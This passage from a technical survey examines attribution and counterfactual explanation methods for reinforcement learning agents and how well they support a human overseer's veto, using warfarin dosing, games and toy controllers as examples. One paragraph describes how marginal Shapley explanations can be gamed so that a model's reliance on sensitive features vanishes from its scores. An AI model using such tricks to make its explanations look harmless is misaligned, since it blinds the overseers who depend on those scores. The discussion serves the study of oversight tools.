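SVERL's outcome attribution has the same problem because it hides features only in the state being explained. Beechey and colleagues chose this so that any change in the return comes from the information available to the agent in that one state. This is the right comparison for a sensor that fails briefly and then recovers.

Outcome scores give odd results when several steps matter together. Suppose the state includes a clock, so the three sightings happen in three different states. In the one-press factory, the light gets an outcome score of 0 in each state, because the agent can still press the button at the other two sightings. In the three-press factory, the light scores 1 in each state, for a total of 3, although the machine is worth only 1. Scores add up to the right total across the features within a state, but not across states.

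Now suppose there is no clock and the three sightings look exactly alike. The agent then visits one state three times, and SVERL hides the light on every visit. The score in the one-press factory rises from 0 to 1. The agent's actions and the machine haven't changed, so the difference comes only from removing a clock that the agent never used.

A broken sensor usually stays broken, so studying its failure requires hiding its reading for the whole run, as Engelhardt and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Hiding the reading in only one state would miss the harm whenever the agent could recover at the next step.

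In principle, one could treat each feature at each step as a separate player. A game with 16 features and 50 steps would then have 800 players and about $7 \times 10^{240}$ subsets of them. Sampling would reduce the work, but each sampled subset would need its own replay of the game with some features hidden at some steps. The result would be 800 scores, far too many for an overseer to read before approving an action.

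Treating whole steps as players reduces the number of players to 50. A person could look at 50 scores, although 50 players still form about $10^{15}$ subsets. Saulières classifies methods of this type as a separate group. They are used to find the time steps, states or actions in a sequence that mattered most for reaching an objective. Some learn a predictive model first, and others use the environment's transition rules directly.

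### From past states to the present action

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that accounts for time but not for consequences. It scores how much earlier states and actions influenced the agent's current action. A person first supplies a diagram of which variables affect which. The method learns the strength of these links from recorded runs and estimates the random disturbances in the case being explained. It then changes one variable slightly, carries the change through the diagram and measures how much the action changes. Joining copies of the diagram end to end extends the method to earlier steps.

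One test used a car that has to reach a point as quickly as possible and stop there. Its policy uses only the remaining distance to decide when to brake, so an ordinary saliency method scores the distance already travelled as zero. Wang and colleagues' method gives both distances the same peak score, 0.502, around when the car starts to brake. The diagram includes the link between them, since a car that has travelled further has less distance left.

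In simplified blackjack, past actions had more influence on the player's fourth decision the closer they were to it, while the influence of the player's hand and the dealer's card stayed flat across the earlier steps. Many scores for a single decision were zero because changing the hand by one point rarely changes the choice between drawing and sticking. Measuring the effect on the action's estimated value instead gave more plausible results in this game.

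Wang and colleagues still recommend the action-based scores as the default. Crop pests, for example, reduce the harvest however much a farmer irrigates, so they would strongly affect the estimated value without being a reason for the amount of water used.

This method could help the pharmacist see how last month's readings led to today's proposal. But it works backwards from the action, and the diagram doesn't include the final reward. Plants A and B would again get identical action-based scores.

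### Crediting steps from recorded results

Another approach starts from the result and identifies the steps that led to it. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a network to predict an episode's total return from the steps so far. Li and colleagues describe a step's credit as the change in the prediction after the network takes in that step's state and action. This is called return decomposition because the credits add up to the predicted total.

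Suppose the network predicts 25 good days for a warfarin patient this month. At the next visit, the patient has started another medicine that strengthens warfarin, and the prediction drops to 15. The visit gets a credit of −10, even if the agent chose the best possible dose that day. Li and colleagues object that RUDDER mixes the agent's influence with chance in this way. The opposite problem arises when an agent is completely reliable. If every recorded episode ends equally well, the prediction never changes and no step gets any credit, much like the perfect tic-tac-toe player whose prediction scores were all zero.

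Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, also predict the final result from recorded episodes, but they build the importance scores into the last stage of the model:

1. A network turns each pair of state and action into a list of numbers, and the episode as a whole into another list.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar outputs, produces one number per step. It takes into account both how similar the steps are and how similar the episodes are.
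3. A linear regression predicts the final reward from these numbers. The weight on a step is its importance.

EDGE needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, so it works without access to the agent's network. Its basic form uses the same weights for all episodes, so it rates step 40 as equally important in every game. Guo and colleagues suggest ways to adapt the weights to a particular episode.

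They test the scores by running the game again. They repeat the recorded actions up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, replace the actions in that run with random ones, and let the agent play on to the end. An explanation does well if randomising a short run changes the result a lot. By this measure, EDGE did better than RUDDER and the other methods in all three games they tested. But the test randomises only one run of steps, so in the one-press factory it would show no effect for any of the three presses.

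Guo and colleagues then used the scores to find the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 games the agent had won, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. They also tried to repair the agent's mistakes by replaying lost games up to ten times each, with random actions at five important steps, and storing any actions that led to a win in a table for the agent to use in future.

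| Game | Random actions at RUDDER's steps | Random actions at EDGE's steps | Repairs at EDGE's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.9 | −65.5 | +2.8 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −32.5 | −35.1 | +2.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −21.8 | −43.5 | +1.2 |

*Changes in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.*

EDGE has a clear lead in Pong. In the other two games, steps chosen by a network with an attention mechanism did nearly as much damage as EDGE's, at −33.9 and −41.2 points. EDGE was also compared only with other attribution methods. Taking random actions at 30 arbitrary steps would presumably lose some games too, and without that baseline it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from choosing the steps well.

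The difference between damage and repair matters more for oversight. Part of it arises because a well-trained agent has more wins to spoil than losses to fix. But the method also has to find better actions by trial and error, because the scores only show where the agent's choice mattered. An overseer with the same scores would know that a step is critical but not whether the proposed action is a mistake or prevents one.

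A step flagged as critical can also come after the real mistake. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake was in the earlier moves that put it there, and an overseer who waits until the paddle misses the ball is too late to veto them.

The scores were more useful against an opponent that had learned to make a simulated runner fall by lying down in front of it. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at the steps that EDGE marked as important in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 points when they used the steps RUDDER marked. Here the scores pointed to a cause, and the researchers had a good idea of how to address it.

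### Leaving some steps to chance

RUDDER and EDGE base their predictions on patterns in past episodes. Other methods change the agent's actions and observe what happens. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent act normally or to blind it and force a random action. The mask must do this without harming the agent's final performance, so it learns to blind the agent where the choice of action hardly matters.

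*RICE* (2024) trains the mask more simply, using the PPO algorithm and adding a bonus whenever the mask blinds the agent. Without the bonus, the mask could preserve the agent's performance by never interfering. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask does not blind the agent there. *RICE* then starts further training from the most important states, which is sensible because the scores show where decisions matter.

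The mask can interfere at several steps in the same episode, which gives it an advantage over methods that change one step at a time. In the three-press factory, it would have to leave every sighting unmasked. In the one-press factory, it could blind the agent at two sightings but not at all three. The choice of which two is arbitrary, so a low score on a press might mean that the press never mattered or that the mask left a different one intact.

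Random actions are also a weak test of a particular proposal. A random choice among the warfarin agent's options will often be harmless for a patient who is doing well. The mask could therefore assign the visit low importance, even though the largest dose increase would be dangerous. The requirement to preserve average performance may also allow a rare disaster, since a rare event changes an average very little.

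*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) replaces the final reward with a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false. The method, HXP, searches a history for the actions that mattered in making the condition true, by considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given time. For the pharmacist, the condition might be that the INR has gone above 4. This improves on a total reward, in which several good days can hide one dangerous day.

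To calculate what would have followed, HXP needs the agent's policy and the environment's transition function, which gives the possible next states and their probabilities. A board game's rules supply this function, but for a patient someone would have to estimate it, and the explanation would be only as accurate as the estimate. Changing the action at one time also brings back the problem of the three sightings. In the one-press factory, no single change makes any difference.

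### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues combine changed actions with Shapley values. The players are the actions of a finished episode, and the method works as follows:

1. Pick a random subset of the steps.
2. Replay the episode in a simulator. At the chosen steps, draw a new action from a *baseline policy*. At the other steps, reuse the recorded action as long as the replay is in the recorded state, and otherwise let the agent's policy choose.
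3. Reuse the recorded chance events whenever the state and the action both match the record, and draw new ones otherwise.
4. Subtract the return of the replay from the recorded return. The difference is the payoff of the subset.

Each replay contributes to every step's score, so the method does not need a separate set of replays for each action.

A simplified version of one of the paper's test games illustrates how this separates skill from luck. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. Both the agent and the baseline policy act at random.

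In an episode on the skill branch that ends with a return of 1, redrawing either the last action alone or both actions lowers the expected return to 0.5. Redrawing only the first action lowers it to 0.75, because half of the replays move to the luck branch. The last action therefore scores (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375, and the first scores (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. On the luck branch, both actions score zero on average over the coin flips.

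Among the methods that Li and colleagues compared, only theirs gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch, though the credit was small. A perfect prediction of the return would be 0.5 on either branch, so a method based on changes in the prediction would give the first action no credit. But the right last action had value only because the agent had chosen the skill branch.

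They also tested whether agents learn better from these credits than from ordinary rewards. In the task with 100 choices, PPO succeeded in about 5% of runs with ordinary rewards and in all runs with the new credits. In a 100-step version of the skill and luck game, several older methods did as well as the new method or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the new method did best when noise was added. Learning is a fairly good test of whether credits point in the right direction on average, but a weaker test of the scores for a single episode, because errors can cancel out over thousands of episodes.

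The choice of baseline policy strongly affects which steps get credit. Li and colleagues scored each step of a 13-step solution to a small grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. With a random baseline, the steps up to the door got about the same credit. With a baseline that always walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost none, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the baseline would not have taken.

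Each set of scores is correct for its own baseline. For a veto, the natural baseline is what would happen if the overseer blocked the action, such as keeping the current dose. A score computed against random doses could make a mediocre proposal look good because most random doses are worse.

The method also has the problem of the three sightings. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, a chain of up to 25 steps, a single wrong action ends the episode with about half the possible return. If the baseline is equally likely to go wrong at each step, each correct action in the longest chain gets 1/25 of the credit, even though blocking any one of them could lose everything at stake.

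The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which is possible for a game but not for a patient. And once a replay departs from the record, it draws new chance events. If a patient bled after a large dose, replaying the case with a smaller dose would show how such patients fare on average. That is useful for judging a policy, but the pharmacist still would not know whether the smaller dose would have prevented this bleed.

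RUDDER, EDGE and Li and colleagues' method all score episodes whose results are already known, but the pharmacist has to decide before there is a result. Some of this knowledge does carry over to new episodes. In Guo and colleagues' attack on the Pong agent, steps that were critical in past games were also critical in new ones, because games by the same agent start in similar ways and tend to follow a similar course. Where patients are similar enough, a pharmacist could likewise use past results to decide which visits to review most closely, but a list of critical visits would not contain a reason to reject today's dose.

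## Altered inputs that are not possible states

A behaviour score depends on the inputs used to compute it, even when it is meant to explain only today's choice. A method estimates how much the latest INR matters by changing it and running the policy again. Gradients use a tiny change, but occlusion and Shapley values use large ones. Large changes can produce a patient who could hardly exist, such as one whose INR fell from 6 to 1.5 overnight without treatment. The policy still returns a dose for this patient, and the method counts that dose like any other.

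### Four tests of an altered input

An altered input can be realistic in four ways, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

1. It resembles real data. Each value is in its normal range, and the values go together as they do in the records.
2. It is *reachable*, which means that it can occur from the starting conditions under the environment's dynamics, whatever actions lead there.
3. It is reachable under this policy, so the agent could get there through its own choices.
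4. It fits the agent's history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode.

The order isn't perfect, since a rare but reachable state may not resemble any state in the records. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) defines a state as reachable if at least one policy arrives there with a probability above a small threshold, and as *on-policy* if the policy under study does. Some valid states are unreachable. In one of the paper's grids, the agent starts at a fixed square on the left and must move right at every step, so it can never reach the top left corner.

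Agents that play Atari games usually receive the latest four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Suppose the ball's position in the four frames is 10, 11, 12 and 13. An attribution method that replaces the third frame with one from another moment might produce 10, 11, 40 and 13. Each frame is possible on its own, but together they show the ball jumping 29 places forward and then 27 back, which can't happen in a game where it moves one place per frame.

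The sequence 40, 41, 42, 43 makes the ball's motion consistent again. Some player could get the ball there, but this agent could not if it always sends the ball down the other side of the screen. The sequence 20, 21, 22, 23 may be common in the agent's own games but still not fit what has just happened in this one. If the agent has a longer memory and has just observed the ball at 7, 8 and 9, the next position cannot be 20.

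An input that fails one of these tests may still be useful. Witty and colleagues deliberately put agents in unreachable states to test how far the agents' skill extended, and an engineer may want to know what a controller does when a sensor breaks. But it is a mistake to treat scores computed from such inputs as a description of normal operation.

### What a network does with an unfamiliar input

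Witty and colleagues trained agents to play Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate action values by a version of Q-learning. After training, they changed small details of the game before it began. In one example, they filled in a single line segment, which left the player slightly closer to finishing, but the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten.

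The agent did worst when the player's starting position was moved or up to four segments were filled in. It mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. It also consistently overestimated the value of states away from its usual course, whereas its errors in normal play were small and went in both directions.

A network's output on an impossible input may be close to arbitrary, because training corrects the network only in states that occur. If networks typically overestimate on such inputs, this would also distort prediction scores computed from them, because the average forecast with features hidden would be too high and revealing the true features would seem to lower it.

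These agents were from 2018 and played only one game. Those that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice the reward in the altered games. *Explore-Go* (2024) explains why broader training helps. A policy trained on few states can pick up accidental correlations, for instance with the background colour, and training on more of the reachable states makes this less likely. But exploration can't take an agent to an impossible state, such as one in which the ball jumps 29 places.

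### Two ways to fill in a hidden feature

Shapley methods need values for the features they hide, and there are two main ways to choose them. *Marginal replacement* draws the hidden features from their overall distribution, whatever the visible features are. *Conditional replacement* draws them only from cases that match the visible features. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the payoffs of a subset $C$ are

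$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\right]$$

where $X_{\bar C}$ stands for the hidden features. Marginal replacement splices together parts of different cases, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that the results generally lie far from the real data. In census records, to take an example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), it can combine "never married" with "husband".

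Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors that always agree, and each reads high half of the time. The controller opens the valve when both are high and keeps it shut when both are low. We never observe what the controller would do if the sensors disagreed. Let $a$ be the probability that it would open the valve if only sensor 1 were high, and $b$ the probability if only sensor 2 were high.

Suppose that both sensors are high now. With both readings hidden, the valve opens with probability 1/2. If the method reveals only sensor 1, marginal replacement sets sensor 2 to high half of the time, so the probability becomes $(1+a)/2$. If it reveals only sensor 2, the probability is $(1+b)/2$. Averaging over the two joining orders gives

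$$\phi_1 = \frac{1+a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

With conditional replacement, either reading settles the other, so each sensor scores 1/4 whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

| Rule in the controller | $a$ | $b$ | Marginal: sensor 1 | Marginal: sensor 2 | Conditional: each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open if sensor 1 is high | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Open if sensor 2 is high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
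| Open if both are high | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The three controllers make the same decision in every state that can occur. Their marginal scores differ only because of what they would do in two impossible states.

Beechey and colleagues recount that people once treated marginal replacement as an easy approximation of conditional replacement, but it later gained defenders of its own. These defenders mainly argue that a feature the model never uses should score zero. Marginal replacement guarantees this, while conditional replacement gives a score of 1/4 to a sensor that the controller ignores, just as it gave credit to the unread distance on the road sign. Defenders of conditional replacement answer that its scores measure the information a feature carries, whether or not the controller reads that feature.

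Marginal scores are also easy to manipulate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers changed models only on unrealistic inputs. The models still relied entirely on sensitive features for real cases, but those features no longer received a score. A developer could use the same trick to make an agent's explanations look harmless without changing any of its real decisions.

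Conditional replacement has faults too. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), it violates some natural axioms and is open to manipulation, even when computed exactly. Estimating it from records can also fail. A robot's joint angles have so many decimals that each value may occur only once. Revealing any one angle then identifies a single recorded state, and the output no longer depends on the other readings. Every feature gets the same score, 1/17 of the total for a robot with 17 readings, so the scores don't show which readings mattered more.

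Another variant draws each hidden feature separately, which also breaks the relationships among those features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes unrealistic inputs more common, yet the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest. An overseer therefore can't treat an explanation's apparent clarity as evidence that it is based on possible cases.

The choice depends on what the overseer is worried about. If sensor 2 might fail, $a$ and $b$ describe what the controller would do next, and marginal scores are informative. If both sensors are working, these numbers are irrelevant to what the plant will do. *Shapley Sets* (2023) adds that scores are especially misleading as a basis for recommending changes when they ignore how one feature affects another. For example, a pharmacist cannot change a warfarin dose and expect later INR results to stay the same.

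### When the policy decides which states occur

An agent's actions affect which states it meets, so some combinations of features are missing from its experience only because the policy avoids them.

Suppose the warfarin agent always cuts the dose after an INR above 4. Under this policy, a high INR followed by a larger dose never occurs. It is still physically possible, since a patient who misreads the label could take a larger dose. Conditional replacement based on the states the policy visits, as in SVERL, leaves this case out. Marginal replacement can include it, but mixes it with cases that no patient could present. Neither method gives the overseer the agent's response to possible states that it normally avoids, which would be the most useful information here.

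Vetoes push an agent into states that its policy would not produce by itself. If the pharmacist blocks a proposed increase, the next state follows from a dose the agent did not choose. An agent that is often vetoed will spend much of its time in such states, so conditional scores computed from unsupervised runs will use the wrong reference distribution.

The right data may also not exist. The records behind Petch and colleagues' agent, for example, contain states that resulted from the doctors' decisions rather than the agent's. Beechey and Şimşek propose correcting for this with importance sampling, which gives a recorded step more weight if the agent would be more likely to take the recorded action than the original decision-maker was. In their small version of Mastermind, this reduced the error of the behaviour payoffs, but data from the agent's own policy still gave better results. They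 also warn that stored experience covers large state spaces only thinly.

Other ways of hiding a feature avoid the choice of distribution but create new problems. One is to replace the missing reading with a special value, but as Beechey and colleagues point out, the agent has no reason to treat this value as a sign that something is missing unless training included it. Another is to train a new policy for each subset of the features, but that policy would solve a different problem and might not act as the original agent would with less information.

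### Policies with memory

A *recurrent* network can remember further back than four frames because it passes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises earlier observations, from each step to the next. Attribution methods usually alter the latest observation but leave the hidden state unchanged.

Suppose a controller stores a running average $m$ of a pressure alarm, which is 1 when the alarm is on and 0 when it is off. At each step it multiplies the old average by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new reading, and it opens the valve whenever $m$ is above 0.5. The alarm has been on for hours, so $m$ is 1. Setting the latest reading to 0 lowers $m$ only to 0.9. The valve stays open, so the alarm gets a score of zero, even though it is the only thing this controller responds to. The valve would shut only if the last seven readings were all set to 0, because $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ is still above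 0.5 and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ is below it.

The zero correctly measures what the latest reading adds to the stored average, but an overseer would probably take it to mean that the alarm does not matter, which would be a mistake.

Even if an analyst alters the whole history and recomputes the hidden state, the result may not be a possible state, because the agent would have acted differently given a different history, and its actions would have changed what it observed next. For example, if the analyst erases the ball from every frame of a recorded Pong game, the frames still show the paddle chasing it. To keep observations, memory and actions consistent, the analyst has to return to the point of the change and run the game on from there.

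### Forty-six claims and three tests

Researchers had been drawing conclusions from saliency maps for several years before Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) systematically examined the practice in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers related to the main saliency methods and found that 11 of them used such maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour.

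The researchers had tested only three of these claims. One test used further runs of the game, and the other two changed the game itself. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, the agent did not collect an extra pellet next to its usual route, which supported the suspicion that it had memorised its path. Greydanus and colleagues' account of the winning shot in Pong is among the 43 untested claims. It is hard to see how anyone could test some of the others, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

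Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention on a game:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the underlying state of the game. Blurring and masking are mostly of this kind.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept of interest. A mirrored wall of bricks with a hole in it is still a wall with a hole.
- A *fat-hand* intervention, a term from research on causation, unintentionally changes other relevant things too. Moving the player to a new position, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

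To test explanations fairly, Atrey and colleagues edited the game state in a simulator and used the game to render the image. This guarantees a correctly rendered image, but the state it shows may still be unreachable in play. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They then compared three types of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring, and masking whole objects.

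In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball get behind it and clear many bricks at once. Saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel. Moving the bricks sideways gave evidence against the popular interpretation that the agent has learned to aim there. Under that interpretation, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel, but it faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it.

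The brightness therefore depended partly on where the tunnel was, so the map was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. The agent may never dig tunnels in some of those places, so it might still aim at the ones it does dig.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score as a clock to look up the next move on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score by resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

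The rewards diverged, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score over time was nearly the same as before. For the object-based maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. All but one are reported as insignificant in the main text, although three of the four have very small p-values in the appendix. All four are weak in any case, and the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

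The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, as the agent's losses confirm. It could not show which changes to the score would be harmful, and an overseer would need to know that. The experiment is also limited because a score that counts down from 3,000 is impossible under the rules, so some of the agent's failures may come from the strangeness of the input and not from the loss of a clock.

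In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent was watching for collisions. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames. For the five enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 in the object-based maps. With the blurring method, they ranged from −0.32 to −0.19, so closer enemies were consistently scored slightly higher. When the team moved the enemies, the relationship almost disappeared for both methods.

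An observer who watched only the recorded games could easily have mistaken the pattern for a cause. However, Amidar's enemies follow fixed tracks, so moving an enemy may put it somewhere it could never be at that moment. The agent may have had no chance to learn to respond to it there.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration and not for explanation. Their evidence comes from one algorithm and two deterministic games, and they describe the choice of model as arbitrary. They also expect their method to work poorly for repeated changes to recurrent agents, because those agents have memory.

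### A later test with four algorithms

Saliency has a better record in more recent work that combines many maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained agents with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. Their main method passes shares of the output back through the network's layers to the pixels, without altering the input. They then added up the shares for each object in the game and averaged them over 50 frames.

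In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total attribution for DQN and QR-DQN but only about 20% for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks cut the reward of DQN and QR-DQN almost to zero, while A2C and PPO played nearly as well as before. Changing the displayed score or the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the four. Gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring all confirmed that DQN and QR-DQN relied more heavily on the bricks.

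Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. In tests where an agent could reach only one of them, it mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the colours. Some agents kept playing a ball that had never earned them a reward, as one would have expected from their saliency totals.

This is good evidence that averaged saliency can reveal which objects an agent depends on. The Breakout result is weaker than the use of four algorithms might suggest, because it effectively compares two families that differ in other ways, including how they store and reuse experience. Like Engelhardt and colleagues' importance figures, the averages are little help in deciding about a single move, though an overseer could learn from them that repainted bricks will be a problem.

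### Generating a state in which the agent would act differently

One can show the overseer a complete alternative state instead of scoring features. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a *counterfactual state* as the current state with a minimal change that makes the policy choose another action. For the pharmacist, it might be the same patient with an INR of 2.1, for whom the agent would have kept the dose.

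The early methods use generative networks, which learn to produce new examples that look like their training data. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) examines whether the resulting pictures look as if they came from the game and whether they help non-experts recognise a flawed agent, and reports that they are useful. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) presents GANterfactual-RL as a method that works with any agent. It groups recorded states by the action the agent took, and a network learns to translate a state from one group into a state from another. A second network learns to distinguish the generated states from real ones, which pushes the first to make them realistic.

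This training aims only to make generated inputs resemble real ones, and it does not always succeed. Saulières reproduces a generated Ms. Pac-Man screen in which the agent supposedly chooses to move left, although Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for states that the agent could actually get to. Starting from the current state, their method tries out sequences of actions in the environment and scores each sequence $A$ by a weighted sum of three quantities:

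- the number of actions in the sequence, since a state that looks similar may be many steps away;
- one minus the probability of the sequence under the agent's own action values, so that the path is typical of the agent;
- the share of simulated runs in which the agent, on arrival, does not choose the intended action.

They explain the second quantity with an agent that needs a key to open a door. If the agent always prefers the blue key, it would be misleading to explain its behaviour with a state in which it has picked up the red one.

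They compared this search with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon past trees and walls, and in the other it has to cross a frozen lake.

| | Dragon: generated | Dragon: searched | Lake: generated | Lake: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a counterfactual state | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| States that are realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
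| Agent takes the intended action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Distance in actions, scaled (1 = not found within 20) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

In the frozen lake environment, every generated state counted as realistic, but none was found within 20 actions of the real one. This was partly because the standard for realism was low, requiring only that a state contain an agent and a goal. More than half of the generated states also failed at their purpose, because the agent did not take the intended action in them.

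In the dragon game, the search found nothing in 123 cases, although in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never take the intended action. The search also rewards paths that are typical of the agent but does not require them. The chosen paths had an average probability of only about 0.2 in the dragon game and 0.4 on the lake. The states are therefore reachable under the dynamics, but many are unlikely for this agent.

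In a study of 121 people, those who had seen the searched states predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen generated ones. The first group was no better at choosing the more suitable of two agents. The study left out unrealistic states, so it could not measure how much harm those do.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), a newer comparison, reports similar results for a larger problem. Its PPO agent uses 38 features to move rental bikes between five stations. Only 82% of the generated states were plausible, compared with all of the states found by search. To count as plausible, a state had to respect the capacity of each station, so a state could pass even if extra bikes had appeared from nowhere.

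The generator took more than half a day to train but then produced each state in less than a millisecond, while the searches took between 35 and 191 seconds. The searches' delay would be acceptable when setting a weekly dose but not when driving a car in traffic.

One search method that Gajcin and colleagues tested goes back several steps, changes the agent's past actions and runs forward again. The resulting state has a consistent history, which matters for an agent with memory. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also uses an earlier state, but generates it with a learned model of the environment, so that the agent would have taken the action the user expected. In a user study, this helped people identify what in the environment had caused a failure. But a learned model can be wrong about which states lead to which, so the generated state may not be reachable.

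Other methods produce whole trajectories. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on earlier work that searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a better outcome and differs from the recorded sequence in at most a fixed number of places. It also describes a method that steers an agent into varied, unfamiliar states and lets users watch what it does from there. These trajectories are reachable if they come from an accurate simulator, and they show the outcomes of the agent's actions as well as the actions themselves.

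A single counterfactual state doesn't show what an action would lead to, even if the state passes all four tests. The pharmacist can learn from the counterfactual patient with an INR of 2.1 where the agent switches from a large dose increase to no change. But the agent could be switching at the wrong point, and the large increase could still cause a bleed.

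## When attribution methods disagree

Suppose the pharmacist opens a second plot for the same proposed dose. The SHAP plot gave the highest score to the low INR, but the new plot, which uses occlusion, gives it to the previous dose. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave this situation its name, the *disagreement problem*. It can arise for three reasons:

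- The two methods calculate different quantities, as occlusion and Shapley values do.
- They estimate the same quantity with different settings, such as other replacement values or fewer samples.
- The plots come from two models that recommend the same dose but rely on different features.

The remedy depends on why the methods disagree. More computing time can remove sampling error, for example, but it cannot reconcile two methods that measure different things.

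### Two cases with exact scores

A controller has three features, each 0 or 1, and acts whenever a score $f$ is above 0.8. All three features are currently 1, and hiding a feature means setting it to 0. Consider two possible formulas for the score:

$$f_A = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3, \qquad f_B = 1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

In $f_A$, features 1 and 2 contribute only together. In $f_B$, either of them is enough.

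| Formula | Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_A$ | Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_A$ | Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_A$ | Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $f_B$ | Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $f_B$ | Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $f_B$ | Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With $f_A$, features 1 and 2 work like the two features of the valve controller. Hiding either one removes the whole product $x_1x_2$ and lowers the output by 1, while hiding feature 3 lowers it by only 0.6, so gradients and occlusion rank features 1 and 2 first. Shapley values split the product equally between features 1 and 2, giving each 0.5, so feature 3 ranks first with 0.6.

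With $f_B$, features 1 and 2 work like the sightings in the one-press factory. Hiding either one doesn't change the output because the other is still there. The derivatives are also 0, but Shapley values split the features' joint contribution equally, so each gets 1/2.

All of these scores are exact, but some of the rankings are more useful to an overseer than others. With $f_A$, the controller acts exactly when features 1 and 2 are both 1. Feature 3 never affects the decision, yet Shapley values rank it first. With $f_B$, the controller acts when at least one of features 1 and 2 is 1. Feature 3 again has no effect, but gradients and occlusion give it the only score above zero. An overseer therefore can't avoid the problem by always trusting the same method.

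Changing the settings of a single method can also reorder the features. If the replacement value for feature 2 is 1 instead of 0, the Shapley values for $f_A$ become 1, 0 and 0.6. Feature 2's score drops to 0 because the replacement no longer changes its value.

Sampling adds noise. A program that estimates the Shapley values for $f_A$ from 10 random joining orders has a 34% chance of ranking feature 1 or feature 2 above feature 3. With 100 orders, the chance is about 3.5%.

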